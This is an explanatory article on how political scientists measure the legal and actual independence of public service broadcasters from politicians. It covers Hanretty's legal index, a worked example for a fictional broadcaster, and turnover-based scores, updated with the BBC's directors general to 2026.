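# Measuring the Independence of Public Broadcasters in Law and in Practice

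## What independence from politicians means for a public broadcaster

Public service broadcasters, such as the BBC in Britain, Rai in Italy and RTVE in Spain, are television and radio organisations with mostly state funding and state-appointed leaders. In many democracies they are among the main sources of news, so they report on the politicians who decide their income and fill their top posts. Laws, charters and statutes give them some protection from politicians, but how well this works day to day varies widely between countries. Political scientists have looked for ways to measure both the legal protection and broadcasters' independence in practice.

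*The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, a doctoral thesis (Hanretty, 2009), opens with a diplomatic dispute that illustrates how much countries differ in the independence of their public broadcasters. In February 2005, Sveriges Television (SVT), Sweden's public television company, launched an advertising campaign called "Fri Television". The slogan meant both that SVT's programmes were free to watch and that they were free from pressure by politicians. For contrast, the advertisements used clips of the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi. Italy's foreign ministry summoned the Swedish ambassador, and Italy's ambassador in Stockholm demanded that SVT stay out of "Italian internal affairs". The Swedish government replied that it could not interfere in any way with what SVT broadcast, and the Italians eventually dropped the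 matter.

The blog post *Swedish Television angers Italians* reports that three Swedish parties of the right and centre worried that a state-owned broadcaster was making political statements, while the Social Democrats and the Left Party did not want to get involved. Hanretty is interested in why neither side understood the other. The Italian government assumed that a government could give its broadcaster orders, and the Swedes could not see why anyone would ask theirs to do so. The European Parliament's 2004 resolution *Freedom of expression and information* had already addressed threats to free expression in the EU "and especially in Italy". Jedlička (2026), in the Czech commentary *Evropská zkušenost*, describes more recent attempts to control public media in Czechia, Austria, Greece and Italy, and a debate in Hungary over how to rebuild a public television service that served the governing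 party for more than a decade.

### Which broadcasters count

The phrase "public service broadcasting" usually describes a kind of programme. Hanretty wanted a definition of the organisation instead, and set four conditions for a public service broadcaster:

- the state provides a large part of its funds, from general taxation or from a licence fee, which is a tax set aside for broadcasting;
- it broadcasts mainly to people who live in that state;
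- organs of the state appoint its highest officers;
- it has the stated aim of providing a broad range of socially useful content.

The second condition excludes services aimed at foreigners, such as the BBC World Service. The first and third exclude Britain's ITV and Channel 4, which have public duties but lack either the state money or the state appointments. Hanretty leaves them out partly for convenience, and partly because there is less reason to suspect that a broadcaster depends on politicians when they neither fund it nor appoint its leaders. The thesis also covers only democracies, where English speakers tend to call such organisations "public broadcasters", using "state broadcasters" for those elsewhere. That leaves forty-nine organisations, thirty-nine of them European.

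### Independence, formal and actual

Hanretty defines political independence as the degree to which a broadcaster's employees make day-to-day decisions about output without acting on instructions, threats or inducements from politicians, or in anticipation of them, and without considering whether a decision would harm those politicians' interests. An editor loses some independence by dropping a story because a minister's office telephoned, or because it might telephone.

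Pressure and dependence are therefore separate. A broadcaster that politicians attack every week may be highly independent if it resists, and resisting may even strengthen it, since each complaint it handles under its own rules gives those rules more weight. Hanretty also calls the absence of pressure sufficient for independence, which is hard to reconcile with the second half of the definition, because a journalist whom nobody has pressed may still go easy on a minister out of habit. Pressure and dependence also affect each other over time, since constant pressure wears people down and politicians who keep failing may stop trying.

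In *Shall the law set them free?*, a study of regulatory agencies such as competition and energy authorities, Hanretty and Koop (2012) separated formal from actual independence. Formal (de jure) independence is the degree of independence from politics contained in the legal instruments that set up and govern a body. Actual (de facto) independence is the degree to which the body makes its decisions independently of politics in practice. Neither depends on how much power the body holds, so an agency with a tiny remit can be completely independent within it.

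Several other virtues are also called independence, and a measure that mixes them up will be misleading. Impartiality is the easiest to confuse with independence. Left-wing journalists may produce left-wing news without any party asking them to, and by Hanretty's definition their broadcaster is still independent, though it may not stay so for long. After 1968, Sweden's public radio and television companies had to hire many young journalists when it was hard to find recruits without a political cause. Politicians came to see the staff as partisans of the left, and the government reorganised the broadcaster.

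Independence is distinct from programme quality. Independent broadcasters may well make better programmes, but Hanretty thought that comparing quality across countries would be too laborious. Viewers may also dislike the traits that independence requires. A broadcaster strong enough to resist politicians might have to be "hierarchical, arrogant, self-possessed and swaggering", which is roughly how some academic critics described the BBC.

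Hanretty sets commercial pressure aside on the grounds that business interests are more scattered than a government's and often conflict. For example, newspaper owners in a number of countries demanded the advertising bans that defenders of public broadcasting admire, because they wanted to protect their own advertising revenue. A broadcaster can be free of ministers and still depend on advertisers, and the measures in this field will mostly miss that dependence.

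Independence from politicians means independence from the opposition as well as the government. In some systems the government dominates the broadcaster, while in others the parties in parliament divide its posts among themselves, a practice Italians call *lottizzazione*. A report to the UN Commission on Human Rights (2005) devoted a section to this practice in public television. Either arrangement makes the news a worse guide for viewers deciding how to vote.

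### How politicians reach the newsroom

Most of the ways politicians can influence a public broadcaster work through its managers, and few involve telling a journalist what to write. Managers usually want esteem, money and a free hand in running the organisation, and they decide which journalists to hire, promote and reassign.

The power to appoint gives politicians influence over a broadcaster with the least effort. A government that puts a sympathiser in charge may never need to give an instruction, because the new chief promotes journalists of similar views, who then choose and frame stories in the way that seems natural to them. Hanretty's definition covers this case because it includes decisions about subordinates' output as well as one's own. The method has limits because politicians usually fill only the board and perhaps the chief executive's post, several levels above the people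 who make the news. Changing staff also achieves little where most journalists avoid taking sides or where house rules are strict. For example, a rule that every claim needs two sources keeps out the wildest accusations regardless of who is working.

The power to dismiss a public broadcaster's leaders works largely by making those who keep their jobs more careful. Ireland's broadcasting act of 1960 let the government remove members of the authority that ran the national broadcaster, RTÉ, and Jack Lynch's government did so in 1972. Parliament restricted the power four years later. Such a power can cause trouble even when nobody is dismissed. A new provision in Lithuania allows the council that oversees the national broadcaster, LRT, to dismiss the director general for a serious breach of duty. Teige (2026), in *Lithuanian Broadcaster Chief Told to Retract Claim*, reports that in December 2026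 the council gave the director general, Monika Garbačiauskaitė-Budrienė, two weeks to withdraw a claim that it had tried to use this provision. The council's chair insists that it never began or considered a dismissal, though it had issued a warning in September over the names of programme suppliers that LRT had not disclosed. Whichever account is right, the director general has a reason to be careful.

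Refusing to reappoint someone draws less attention than dismissing them, because the term just ends. Among the regulators that Hanretty and Koop studied, this was by far the most common way for a government to impose its own direction. In Portugal, the government did not reappoint the head of the competition authority, Abel Mateus, who had argued with ministers over aggressive measures against former state-owned utilities. A chief who hopes for a second term has good reason to avoid displeasing the minister well before the first one ends. The threat is weaker when terms are long, when the law forbids reappointment, or when the chief is close to retirement and wants nothing more from politicians.

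Funding can also give politicians influence over a broadcaster, and the timetable matters as much as the sum. Politicians decide an annual grant every year, but a licence fee that rises automatically leaves them very little to decide. UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) explains that ministers are preparing the next of the BBC's periodic charters, which will set its governance, regulation and funding from 2028. A second parliamentary committee warned in UK Parliament's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026) that the BBC is already under significant financial pressure and that any new duties must come with matching funds. Meanwhile, BBC journalists are covering the ministers who are preparing the charter, and an editor can be aware of the connection without anyone mentioning it.

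Political pressure through permissions is less visible, because outsiders see only an administrative decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Some broadcasters need a minister's consent to borrow above a certain amount, start a new service or hand work to a subcontractor. A minister can delay the request after an unwelcome programme, or grant it once the broadcaster has moved a particular person or changed a particular policy.

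Questioning is the last of the legal means. Parliaments are entitled to ask how a broadcaster spends public money, and Hanretty concedes that nobody can say exactly where scrutiny turns into harassment. Repeated hostile questions hurt the reputation of the people who must answer them, more so in person than in writing. Psychologists who study accountability have found that people tend to conform when they know their audience's opinions beforehand, and the party affiliations of parliamentary committee members are known. An executive can avoid more hostile questions by keeping off the subject, making everything bland, or running something that will please the questioner.

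Politicians can also act without any legal power, by writing angry letters, refusing to appear on programmes or campaigning against the licence fee. In 2009, newspapers linked to Berlusconi told their readers not to pay the fee that funds Rai (Index on Censorship 2009). Hanretty argues that informal pressure of this kind depends mostly on the legal powers behind it, since a complaint carries more weight when it comes from someone who can cut the budget. That is plausible, but if newspapers friendly to a politician can frighten a broadcaster without legal powers behind them, a study of legal powers alone will miss part of the danger.

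### Where law and practice part

The rules on these powers may not tell researchers how independent a broadcaster is, as Italy's experience suggests. When parliament debated the reform of Rai in the 1960s, Senator Jaures Busoni warned that even good laws might go unobserved in a country without a democratic tradition. The 1975 reform let a parliamentary committee elect ten of Rai's sixteen board members, four of them from names that the regions put forward, but the committee ignored the regions. The state holding company that owned Rai was supposed to elect the other six. In practice, the committee agreed a package for the whole board and informed the company's president.

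A later law, passed in 2004, contained no provision for dismissing board members. In 2007 the same committee nevertheless passed a motion calling on Rai's president, Claudio Petruccioli, to resign, and two other board members offered their resignations. Spain's 1980 law required the government to consult RTVE's administrative council before naming a director general, but governments in effect bypassed the council. The pattern extends beyond southern Europe and into the present. State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in South Asia* (2026) is subtitled "Reform on Paper, Control in Practice".

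The gap between law and practice can also run the other way, with politicians leaving their legal powers unused. Hanretty and Koop point out that drafters in Commonwealth countries often give ministers wide discretion that they mean only for unforeseen events. The BBC is the best-known example among broadcasters. Its charters long gave the monarch the formal power to appoint its governors, but in practice a minister or the prime minister chose them, and an independent panel began drawing up the list of candidates only in 1995. On paper this is weak protection. Hanretty retells a meeting at which Italian visitors asked how minorities could feel safe when a member of the majority appointed the board. The British replied that a minister stopped being merely a party representative on becoming a minister of the Queen. That answer was partly self-flattering, but in Hanretty's comparison of six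 countries, the systems in which governments nominated the board produced the least partisan members.

Ministers have their own reasons not to interfere. Hanretty and Koop mention that an independent body can take the blame for unpopular decisions, that some politicians think interference is improper, and that others fear the criticism it would bring. Hanretty's thesis adds that politicians gain from changing news staff only if different journalists would produce different coverage, so they have less to gain where strict professional rules govern the newsroom. None of these reasons appears in a statute, and a new government may see things differently. Restraint based on custom can also end without any change to the legal text.

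### Why researchers use proxies

Actual independence therefore has to be established separately, which is difficult under this definition. To measure it directly, a researcher would have to reconstruct the day-to-day decisions of hundreds of journalists and the reasons for them. The most telling decisions leave no record, such as when an editor thinks it wiser not to request an interview. Journalists can describe their work in surveys, but Hanretty doubted that their answers could be used to rank broadcasters in several countries with confidence. Hanretty and Koop cite one scholar who closely studied individual regulators, but they judged this approach far too complex to repeat for enough agencies to allow statistical analysis.

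Researchers therefore rely on a proxy, something they can count in place of something they cannot observe. Hanretty's proxy is how often the chief executive changes, especially after a change of government. The same value of any proxy can have more than one cause. A chief executive whom politicians leave alone may be independent or may be doing what they want, and the two cases look alike from outside. Political scientists call this observational equivalence. A year without public rows between a government and its broadcaster has the same two possible explanations.

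Because each proxy can be wrong in a different way, researchers use scores given to laws, the turnover of chief executives, statistical comparisons of the two, expert questionnaires, programme content, surveys of journalists and audiences, and cases where the rules changed.

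## Turning legal safeguards into a score

To score a law, a researcher asks the same questions of every statute, gives each answer a number and combines the numbers. Economists developed the technique to test whether central banks that could resist politicians kept inflation lower. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. Earlier comparisons had covered only industrial countries. They coded only a few narrow and fairly precise features of each bank's charter, and measured separately how the country applied it.

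Their index has sixteen questions, each scored from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). A governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, a five-year term 0.5 and a term under four years 0. The rules on the governor count for 20 per cent of the total, the bank's role in making policy for 15, its stated objectives for 15, and limits on its lending for 50. Half the score therefore depends on lending limits, which are specific to central banks, and part of the rest has little to do with independence from politicians. For example, a charter that lists full employment beside price stability loses marks, although that clause gives ministers no power over the governor.

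*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) adapted the method for regulatory agencies in seventeen Western European countries. Its index has twenty-one questions in five groups: the head of the agency, its management board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over its money and organisation, and its regulatory powers. The score is the average of the five group averages. The highest score among 106 cases was 0.83, and about a fifth scored 0 because a ministry did the regulating itself. Because the groups count equally, questions in smaller groups carry more weight. The single question about regulatory powers counts for a fifth of the score, as much as the six questions about the head combined.

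### Thirteen questions about a broadcaster

Hanretty built a similar index for public service broadcasters, with thirteen questions in two groups. Seven concern the ways politicians can punish or reward a broadcaster whose leaders are already in place. The other six concern appointments, covering the length of term, the appointing body and the rules on dismissal for both the upper layer of management (such as the BBC's former Board of Governors) and the lower one (usually the director general).

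The grades fall as politicians get more frequent chances to act and need fewer people's consent. On funding, a licence fee that rises automatically earns 1, a fee that politicians adjust at their discretion 0.75, advertising 0.5, a grant covering several years 0.25 and an annual grant 0. Appointment by an independent body earns 1, by a complex mix of cabinet and legislature 0.75, by the legislature 0.5, by the cabinet as a whole 0.25 and by one or two ministers 0. A broadcaster with no duty to report to parliament earns 1, and one whose executives must appear in person more than once a year earns 0.

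Some boards, such as Rai's under the 1975 law, fit no single grade. Hanretty graded the state shareholder's six seats 0.25 and the parliamentary committee's ten seats 0.75, which averages 0.56 across the board. Giving the ten seats 0.5, the index's ordinary grade for a legislature, would have lowered the average to 0.41. The choice changes Rai's total by little more than 0.01, but another careful reader of the law could have graded the seats differently.

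Hanretty's final score is the mean of two averages, one of the seven grades and one of the six. A made-up broadcaster in a fictional country, Ruritania, illustrates the arithmetic.

| Question | Rule in Ruritania | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions and rewards** | | |
| Reporting to government | Written report once a year | 0.66 |
| Reporting to parliament | Appearance in person once a year | 0.33 |
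| Borrowing | Needs a minister's permission | 0 |
| New services and subcontracting | No permission needed | 1 |
| State ownership | The state owns the whole company | 0 |
| Length of service contract | Five years | 0.6 |
| Funding | Licence fee, adjusted at politicians' discretion | 0.75 |
| **Appointments** | | |
| Board: term | Four years | 0.4 |
| Board: who appoints | The cabinet collectively | 0.25 |
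| Board: dismissal | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.5 |
| Director general: term | Five years | 0.6 |
| Director general: who appoints | The board, counted as an independent body | 1 |
| Director general: dismissal | Whenever the board wishes | 0 |

The first seven grades add up to 3.34, an average of 0.477. The other six add up to 2.75, an average of 0.458. The mean of the two averages is 0.47. The real broadcasters that Hanretty scored ranged from 0.15 to 0.82, so Ruritania's score is close to the middle of that range.

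Now suppose that Ruritania replaces the licence fee with a grant that parliament votes every year. The funding grade drops from 0.75 to 0, the average for sanctions and rewards drops to 0.37, and the score drops from 0.47 to 0.41. Politicians now control the broadcaster's income each year, but the score has moved by only about a twelfth of the distance between the weakest and strongest real laws. No single rule can change the score much, because each question on sanctions and rewards counts for one fourteenth of the total and each question on appointments for one twelfth.

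Hanretty checked the index against a model law on public broadcasting that Rumphorst published in 1999. The model law would have scored higher than every law in the sample except Switzerland's. This is some evidence that the index gives high scores to laws a specialist would recommend, though the index and the model law may rest on the same mistaken assumptions about what protects a broadcaster.

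### Scoring by the weakest rule

Averaging lets a strong rule make up for a weak one. Gran and Patterson objected to this in a 2006 working paper on children's ombudspersons, the officials who defend children's interests. They argued that an agency is only as independent in practice as its weakest legal guarantee, because politicians will attack there. On this view, an agency's score should be the lowest grade that any of its guarantees receives.

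Ruritania's broadcaster then scores 0, both before and after the loss of its licence fee. Its ranking can change too. In a hypothetical neighbouring country, the broadcaster borrows money and starts services freely, the state holds only a minority of its shares, and nobody can dismiss its leaders over policy. Its other safeguards are poor. Its executives appear in person before government and parliament once a year. It has a three-year service contract and a multi-year grant, and the cabinet appoints its board and director general for terms of under four years. The neighbour's average is 0.42, below Ruritania's original 0.47, but its lowest grade is 0.2, so it ranks below Ruritania by the average and above it by the weakest rule.

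Gran and Patterson's argument is persuasive when one power might be enough to control a broadcaster, such as an unlimited power to dismiss its leaders. It works badly with Hanretty's questions, several of which concern much weaker powers. Ruritania gets a 0 for needing permission to borrow, but a minister can exploit that only when the broadcaster wants a loan. It gets another 0 because its board can dismiss the director general at will, although no politician holds that power. Any broadcaster mostly owned by the state, such as Rai, would score 0 overall, however good its other rules were.

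Hanretty replied to Gran and Patterson that countries scoring well on one group of questions also score well on the other. The correlation between the two averages is 0.91, out of a maximum of 1, so a broadcaster is unlikely to have excellent rules on appointments and very poor ones on everything else. It could still have a single bad rule among good ones, because a group average can hide a 0 just as the total can.

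### Weights, order and silence

The averages also depend on assumptions about the questions. In a 2012 article, *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop reviewed the existing indexes for regulators, courts and central banks and found the same faults in many of them. Some, including Gilardi's, gave agencies higher scores for having wider powers. If high-scoring regulators get better results, a researcher then cannot tell whether independence or power was responsible. Hanretty's questions for broadcasters avoid this fault but have some of the others.

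One difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each rule. Cukierman and colleagues chose the weights that seemed most plausible, while other researchers weighted every rule equally because they did not know which mattered most. Equal weighting is still a judgment about how much each rule matters. Hanretty's index gives permission to borrow the same weight as control of the broadcaster's main income, though few editors would expect the two to be equally useful to a minister.

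The order of the answers is open to dispute as well. Advertising scores lower than a licence fee in Hanretty's index, although politicians can hardly control the decisions of hundreds of advertisers. Hanretty reasons that advertising income is volatile, so a broadcaster may have to ask the government for money just when it is weakest, and that advertisements undermine its claim to public funds. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation disputed the placing of annual grants at the bottom of the scale. It maintained that the licence fee it received until 1948 had never protected it from interference, and that the annual grants it received afterwards were compatible with independent programming.

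Even when the answers are ranked correctly, the gaps between their scores may be wrong. Gilardi gives a post 1 if the holder cannot be reappointed, 0.5 if one reappointment is possible and 0 if there is no limit on reappointments. Hanretty and Koop point out that people who have served two terms may not want a third, so going from one reappointment to unlimited reappointments may reduce independence much less than going from none to one.

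Indexes differ most obviously in how they score a law's silence. If a statute contains nothing on dismissing the head, Cukierman and colleagues award 1, reasoning that nobody has the power, while Gilardi awards 0.33. A grade of 1 would overstate the protection in the 2004 law on Rai, whose silence on dismissal did not prevent the motion against the broadcaster's president. Cukierman and colleagues acknowledged that no law can cover every situation, and that tradition fills the gaps "at best" and "power politics at worst". Custom can also change how a written rule works. An index that grades only the BBC's charter, for instance, leaves out the independent panel's list of candidates.

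### Estimating the weights from data

Hanretty and Koop instead used the laws themselves to estimate which questions belong together and how much each should count. Their method, a latent trait model, comes from educational testing, where examiners cannot observe a pupil's ability directly but can infer it from the pattern of answers. A useful question is one that able pupils tend to get right and weaker pupils tend to get wrong. Here the pupils are regulators, the exam questions are about their statutes, and the unobserved ability, or latent trait, is formal independence.

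For each regulator and each question, the model has the form

x = α + βθ + ε

where θ is the regulator's formal independence, α reflects how easily regulators in general reach the higher answers to that question, and ε is random error. The discrimination parameter, β, measures how strongly the answers rise with independence, and it does the work of a weight. The value x decides which graded answer the regulator gives, according to the thresholds it passes. A computer estimates the parameters and thresholds together from all the answers, so nobody has to assume that questions count equally or that answers are evenly spaced.

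The data came from a survey of regulators around the world in seven sectors, including energy, telecommunications and food safety. Hanretty and Koop approached 502 organisations and used answers from 175. To check that officials had described their laws correctly, they read the statutes of twenty European competition authorities. Agreement between the officials' answers and the researchers' reading was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agencies in richer countries were more likely to reply, so the results may not apply to the poorest countries.

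Hanretty and Koop dropped four questions and estimated the model again. The parameter for whether an agency had sole authority in its sector was close to zero. The other three questions covered reports to the legislature, who appoints the head and who appoints the board, and their answers tended to show the opposite of what the scoring assumed. Regulators with heavier duties to report to the legislature had more formal independence by the other measures, and so did those whose leaders the executive appointed. Hanretty and Koop had already doubted that appointment by parliament should score higher than appointment by the executive, because a cabinet with a parliamentary majority may control both, and some voting systems let every party put its own people on the board.

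Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?* gives the remaining questions widely varying weights: 1.52 for whether the head may hold another public post, 1.35 for whether board members can be reappointed, 0.58 for dismissal of the head, and only 0.13 for the source of the agency's money. The answers on term length were spaced fairly evenly, as the older indexes had assumed. Laws that set no term of office tended to be weak overall, but an agency whose law did not mention dismissal could be more independent than one whose law had an explicit but weak rule.

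The method gives a question a high weight when its answers correlate with the answers to the others. Funding gets a low weight because the source of an agency's money is nearly unrelated to the rest of its statute, but a minister who controls the money may still have considerable influence. Hanretty and Koop acknowledged that the choice of appointing body, similarly, might still affect independence in practice. Their weights also come from data on regulators, and Hanretty's thirty-six broadcasters would be a small sample for estimating new ones. Removing the three matching questions from the broadcaster index and weighting the others as before would lower Ruritania's original score from 0.47 to 0.44.

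### Who appoints, and whom they choose

Hanretty had already found the appointing body difficult to assess while studying six broadcasters: Rai, RTVE, the BBC, Ireland's RTÉ, Denmark's DR and the Swedish companies that became SVT. The index grades reflect a theory about veto players, actors who must consent to a decision. Suppose that two parties govern together, a third is in opposition, and the broadcaster's board has one neutral member. A minister who appoints alone will replace that member with a supporter. A cabinet must agree on someone both governing parties accept. If the law requires a two-thirds majority that the coalition lacks, the opposition must agree too, each side blocks the other's supporters, and the neutral member stays. More veto players should therefore mean fewer partisans on the board.

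Hanretty looked up the careers of board members in reference books such as *Who's Who* and in newspaper archives. He counted members as partisan if they had stood for or held elected office, worked for a party, or worked for an organisation closely tied to one, such as a Labour-affiliated trade union in Britain. He calculated the share of partisans on each board in each year. The average was 41.4 per cent where parliament chose most of the board and 31.6 per cent where the government did. Rai's board from 1975 to 1993, chosen mostly by a parliamentary committee, averaged 57.6 per cent, against about 33 per cent for the BBC and 28 per cent for RTÉ.

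Hanretty's explanation is that politicians fill several board seats at once. A minister knows few suitable people in rival parties, and finds it simpler to pick neutral figures. Parties in parliament would have to negotiate at length to agree on neutral names, so each nominates its own people, which produces a balanced board of partisans. In Italy in 1984, an attempt to fill seats without a deal between the parties failed. Romano Prodi, a Christian Democrat who headed the state holding company that owned Rai, wanted to use his legal right to nominate six board members. The Socialist prime minister, Bettino Craxi, replied that he would count all six as Christian Democrats, even if they carried Socialist party cards. Hanretty adds that parliamentary appointments usually come with shorter terms, which leave members less time to adopt the broadcaster's outlook in place of their party's.

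At the first meeting of Rai's new board after the 1975 reform, members quarrelled along party lines over the order of business, and the two Communists walked out. Hanretty argues that divided boards are worse at defending a broadcaster and can leave senior posts empty for months.

The evidence for the difference is weaker than the averages suggest. Hanretty's test gives a probability of about 2 in 10,000 that a gap this large would arise by chance, but it treats some 280 yearly figures as separate observations, though they come from only six broadcasters and many of the same people sat on a board year after year. The gap also depends partly on how Hanretty classified Italy's system. From 1993 to 2004 the presiding officers of the two chambers of parliament chose Rai's board, and Hanretty put this system on the government side because both officers came from the governing majority. The board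 had few partisans, which helped to lower the government average.

Changes over time give mixed support. In Sweden the share of partisans rose from 34.3 to 39.5 per cent after parliament gained a larger role in 1993. In Denmark it fell from 46.3 to 33.3 per cent after 1987, which Hanretty attributes to ministers gaining seats at parliament's expense. But the 1987 law cut the ministers' seats from three on a board of at least fifteen to one of eleven, and they gained seats only in 2002. In Spain, parliament chose RTVE's board by a two-thirds majority, yet only about 26 per cent of its members were partisans under the 1980 law. Hanretty suspects that the board mattered little to the parties because the government chose the director general itself.

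The share of partisans on a board also does not show which party they favour. In Britain, Conservative governments appointed twenty-two politically active governors to the BBC, including eight Conservatives and eleven Labour supporters. In Ireland, fourteen of the seventeen partisans on RTÉ's board had been active in parties that were in government when they were appointed. An Irish board with fewer partisans than a Danish one could therefore lean further towards the government, while the parties on the Danish board kept one another in check. Moving the choice of Ruritania's board from the cabinet to parliament would raise its original score from 0.47 to 0.49. On Hanretty's evidence, the change would probably bring more party politicians onto the board, though perhaps fewer from the government's side.

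## Counting how often broadcaster chiefs leave after a change of government

Scoring a law does not show whether politicians obey it. Some evidence comes from comparing the dates when chief executives take office and leave with the dates when governments change, both of which are public in most democracies. Economists used such dates to measure the independence of central banks, and Hanretty adapted their method to broadcasters.

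### Two counts borrowed from central banks

Cukierman and colleagues used the turnover of governors to measure how governments treated central banks in practice, because higher scores on their index of legal independence went with lower inflation only in industrial countries. In developing countries, turnover was a better guide to inflation. The turnover rate (TOR) is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays in office, so an average of five years gives a TOR of 0.2 and an average of two years gives 0.5.

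Cukierman and Webb (1995), in *Political Influence on the Central Bank*, studied how often central bank governors left soon after a political change. Their measure, political vulnerability (VUL), is the share of government changes followed within six months by a change of chief executive. If a country has had eight changes of government and the chief left within six months of two of them, VUL is 0.25.

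For broadcasters, Hanretty counted changes of director general, or of president where there is only one board. The argument for TOR is that chiefs who leave quickly never learn enough about the broadcaster to defend it. A chief who has outlasted a parliament may know more about the broadcaster than most members of parliament do. Hanretty's histories of six broadcasters support this. Lasting rules on news content came from long-serving directors general, such as John Reith at the BBC and Olof Rydbeck in Sweden. Journalists have little reason to adapt to the rules of a chief who will soon leave.

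Hanretty and Koop justify TOR differently for regulators. Politicians may dismiss a chief they dislike or decline to reappoint them, or the chief may expect this and resign, so high turnover can be a symptom of interference. They admit that this reasoning is less rigorous than the case for VUL, because chiefs also leave for better jobs or retire. The reason a chief left matters much more if short tenures are only a symptom of interference than if they themselves weaken a broadcaster.

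To justify VUL, Hanretty considers the ways a chief might leave soon after a new government arrives, and counts them all as signs of dependence. The term may end then by design, as it did in Spain until 2006, in which case each government in effect chooses its own chief. It may end then by coincidence, but the successor may still look like the government's choice. A chief who leaves early may have had to resign, probably over something connected with the government, or may have left voluntarily so that the new ministers could influence the choice of a successor.

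The weak point of VUL is that it also counts departures that follow a change of government by coincidence. If chiefs stay five years on average and leave for reasons unrelated to politics, about one six-month period in ten will include a departure, so VUL will be around 0.1 without any interference. With an average stay of two years, it will be nearer 0.25.

Hanretty averages the two measures and subtracts the result from 1, so that a higher score means more independence:

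I = 1 − (TOR + VUL) / 2

A broadcaster whose chiefs last four years on average has a TOR of 0.25. If it also lost its chief after one in four changes of government, its VUL is 0.25 and its score is 0.75. Hanretty averages the two measures because they may pick up different aspects of dependence and because combining them may reduce the error in each. Their correlation across the broadcasters is 0.675, partly because frequent departures for any reason raise TOR and also make it more likely that one will follow a change of government. The measures also share some errors, since a chief who retires for health reasons just after an election raises both.

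### Thirty-six scores

Hanretty collected the tenures of 266 chief executives from broadcasters' websites and newspaper archives, often going back to the broadcaster's founding or its first appointment under democracy. The thirty-six cases cover thirty-four organisations, because Rai and French public television each appear twice, before and after a law that substantially changed their protection.

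| Range | Broadcasters and scores |
|---|---|
| 0.90 and above | SRG SSR (Switzerland) 0.96; NRK (Norway) 0.93; Yle (Finland) 0.92; ZDF (Germany) 0.91; ABC (Australia) 0.91 |
| 0.85 to 0.89 | BBC (United Kingdom) 0.89; DR (Denmark) 0.89; Televisión Nacional (Chile) 0.89; RTÉ (Ireland) 0.88; NHK (Japan) 0.87; VRT (Flanders) 0.87; SVT (Sweden) 0.86; CBC (Canada) 0.86; ORF (Austria) 0.85 |
| 0.75 to 0.84 | Eesti Televisioon (Estonia) 0.82; Rai (Italy), 1975–93, 0.81; RTBF (French-speaking Belgium) 0.79; IBA (Israel) 0.79; TVNZ (New Zealand) 0.78; Corporation for Public Broadcasting (United States) 0.75; TVP (Poland) 0.75; Latvian Television 0.75 |
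| 0.50 to 0.74 | French public television, 1973–82, 0.72; French public television, 1982–2000, 0.72; RTV Slovenija 0.68; TVR (Romania) 0.65; Czech Television 0.64; SABC (South Africa) 0.59; RTP (Portugal) 0.57; RTVE (Spain) 0.56; Bulgarian National Radio 0.56; LRT (Lithuania) 0.53 |
| Below 0.50 | Rai (Italy), 1993–2004, 0.42; Slovak Television 0.39; MTV (Hungary) 0.36; Bulgarian National Television 0.27 |

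Switzerland's score of 0.96 leaves about 0.08 for TOR and VUL together, so its chiefs must have stayed for at least eleven years on average. For Bulgarian television the two add up to about 1.46. VUL cannot exceed 1, so the broadcaster's chiefs must have lasted at most a little over two years on average, and less if some survived a change of government. In Hungary, none of MTV's fourteen directors general completed a full term, and six served less than a year.

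Many of the low scores are for formerly communist countries, but the upheaval of the early 1990s explains little of the turnover there. Hanretty checked this by finding the shortest-serving chief in each of the nine such countries, and six of the nine had taken office after 1999.

The score distinguishes between broadcasters better at the bottom of the scale than at the top. If average tenure falls from twenty years to ten, the score drops by 0.025, but if it falls from four years to two, the score drops by 0.125. Hanretty concedes that differences near the top mean little. BBC directors general tended to retire after seven or ten years and Swiss ones after twenty, probably because competition for the British job is stiffer. No broadcaster can score 1, since even the most independent chief eventually retires or dies. Where the law limits each chief to a single six-year term, TOR cannot fall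 below one sixth and the score cannot rise above 0.92, even though such a rule helps to protect the chief.

Hanretty's *Explaining the de facto independence of public service broadcasters* (2009) uses measures of this kind to test whether stronger laws go with greater independence. Its data are in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. Hanretty restated the turnover measure in a book chapter in 2011. The BBC's score covers 1944 to 2006, and Rai's second score ends in 2004, so anyone who wants a current figure has to continue the count.

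### The BBC since 2000

Five permanent directors general have come and gone at the BBC since January 2000, and a sixth is in office.

| Director general | In office | Years | Time since the last change of prime minister, on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Dyke | January 2000 – January 2004 | 4.0 | More than 6 years |
| Mark Thompson | June 2004 – September 2012 | 8.2 | 28 months |
| George Entwistle | September – November 2012 | 0.15 | 30 months |
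| Tony Hall | April 2013 – August 2020 | 7.4 | 13 months |
| Tim Davie | September 2020 – April 2026 | 5.6 | 21 months |
| Matt Brittin | since May 2026 | | |

The five completed tenures add up to about 25.4 years, an average of 5.1, so TOR is 0.20. Britain has had eight new prime ministers in the same period: Gordon Brown in 2007, David Cameron in 2010, Theresa May in 2016, Boris Johnson in 2019, Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak in 2022, Keir Starmer in 2024 and Andy Burnham in 2026. No director general left within six months of any of these changes. VUL is therefore 0 and the score is 1 − 0.20/2 = 0.90, almost the same as Hanretty's 0.89 for the years to 2006.

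The six-month window for the most recent change is still open. Burnham took office on 20 July 2026 (Schumacher, 2026, *UK*), so the window runs until 20 January 2027. Brittin was still in the job in early December, when Loxley interviewed him about his first six months (Loxley, 2026, *BBC director-general Matt Brittin confirms Radio 4 Extra closure remains on track*). If Brittin left before the window closed, VUL would rise to one in eight and the score would fall to about 0.82.

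A VUL of 0 is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Chiefs stay about five years, so the chance that one leaves in any given six months is roughly one in ten. If politics had no influence on when chiefs left, the chance of seeing no departures in the seven completed windows would be about one in two. A broadcaster under moderate pressure could easily score 0 too.

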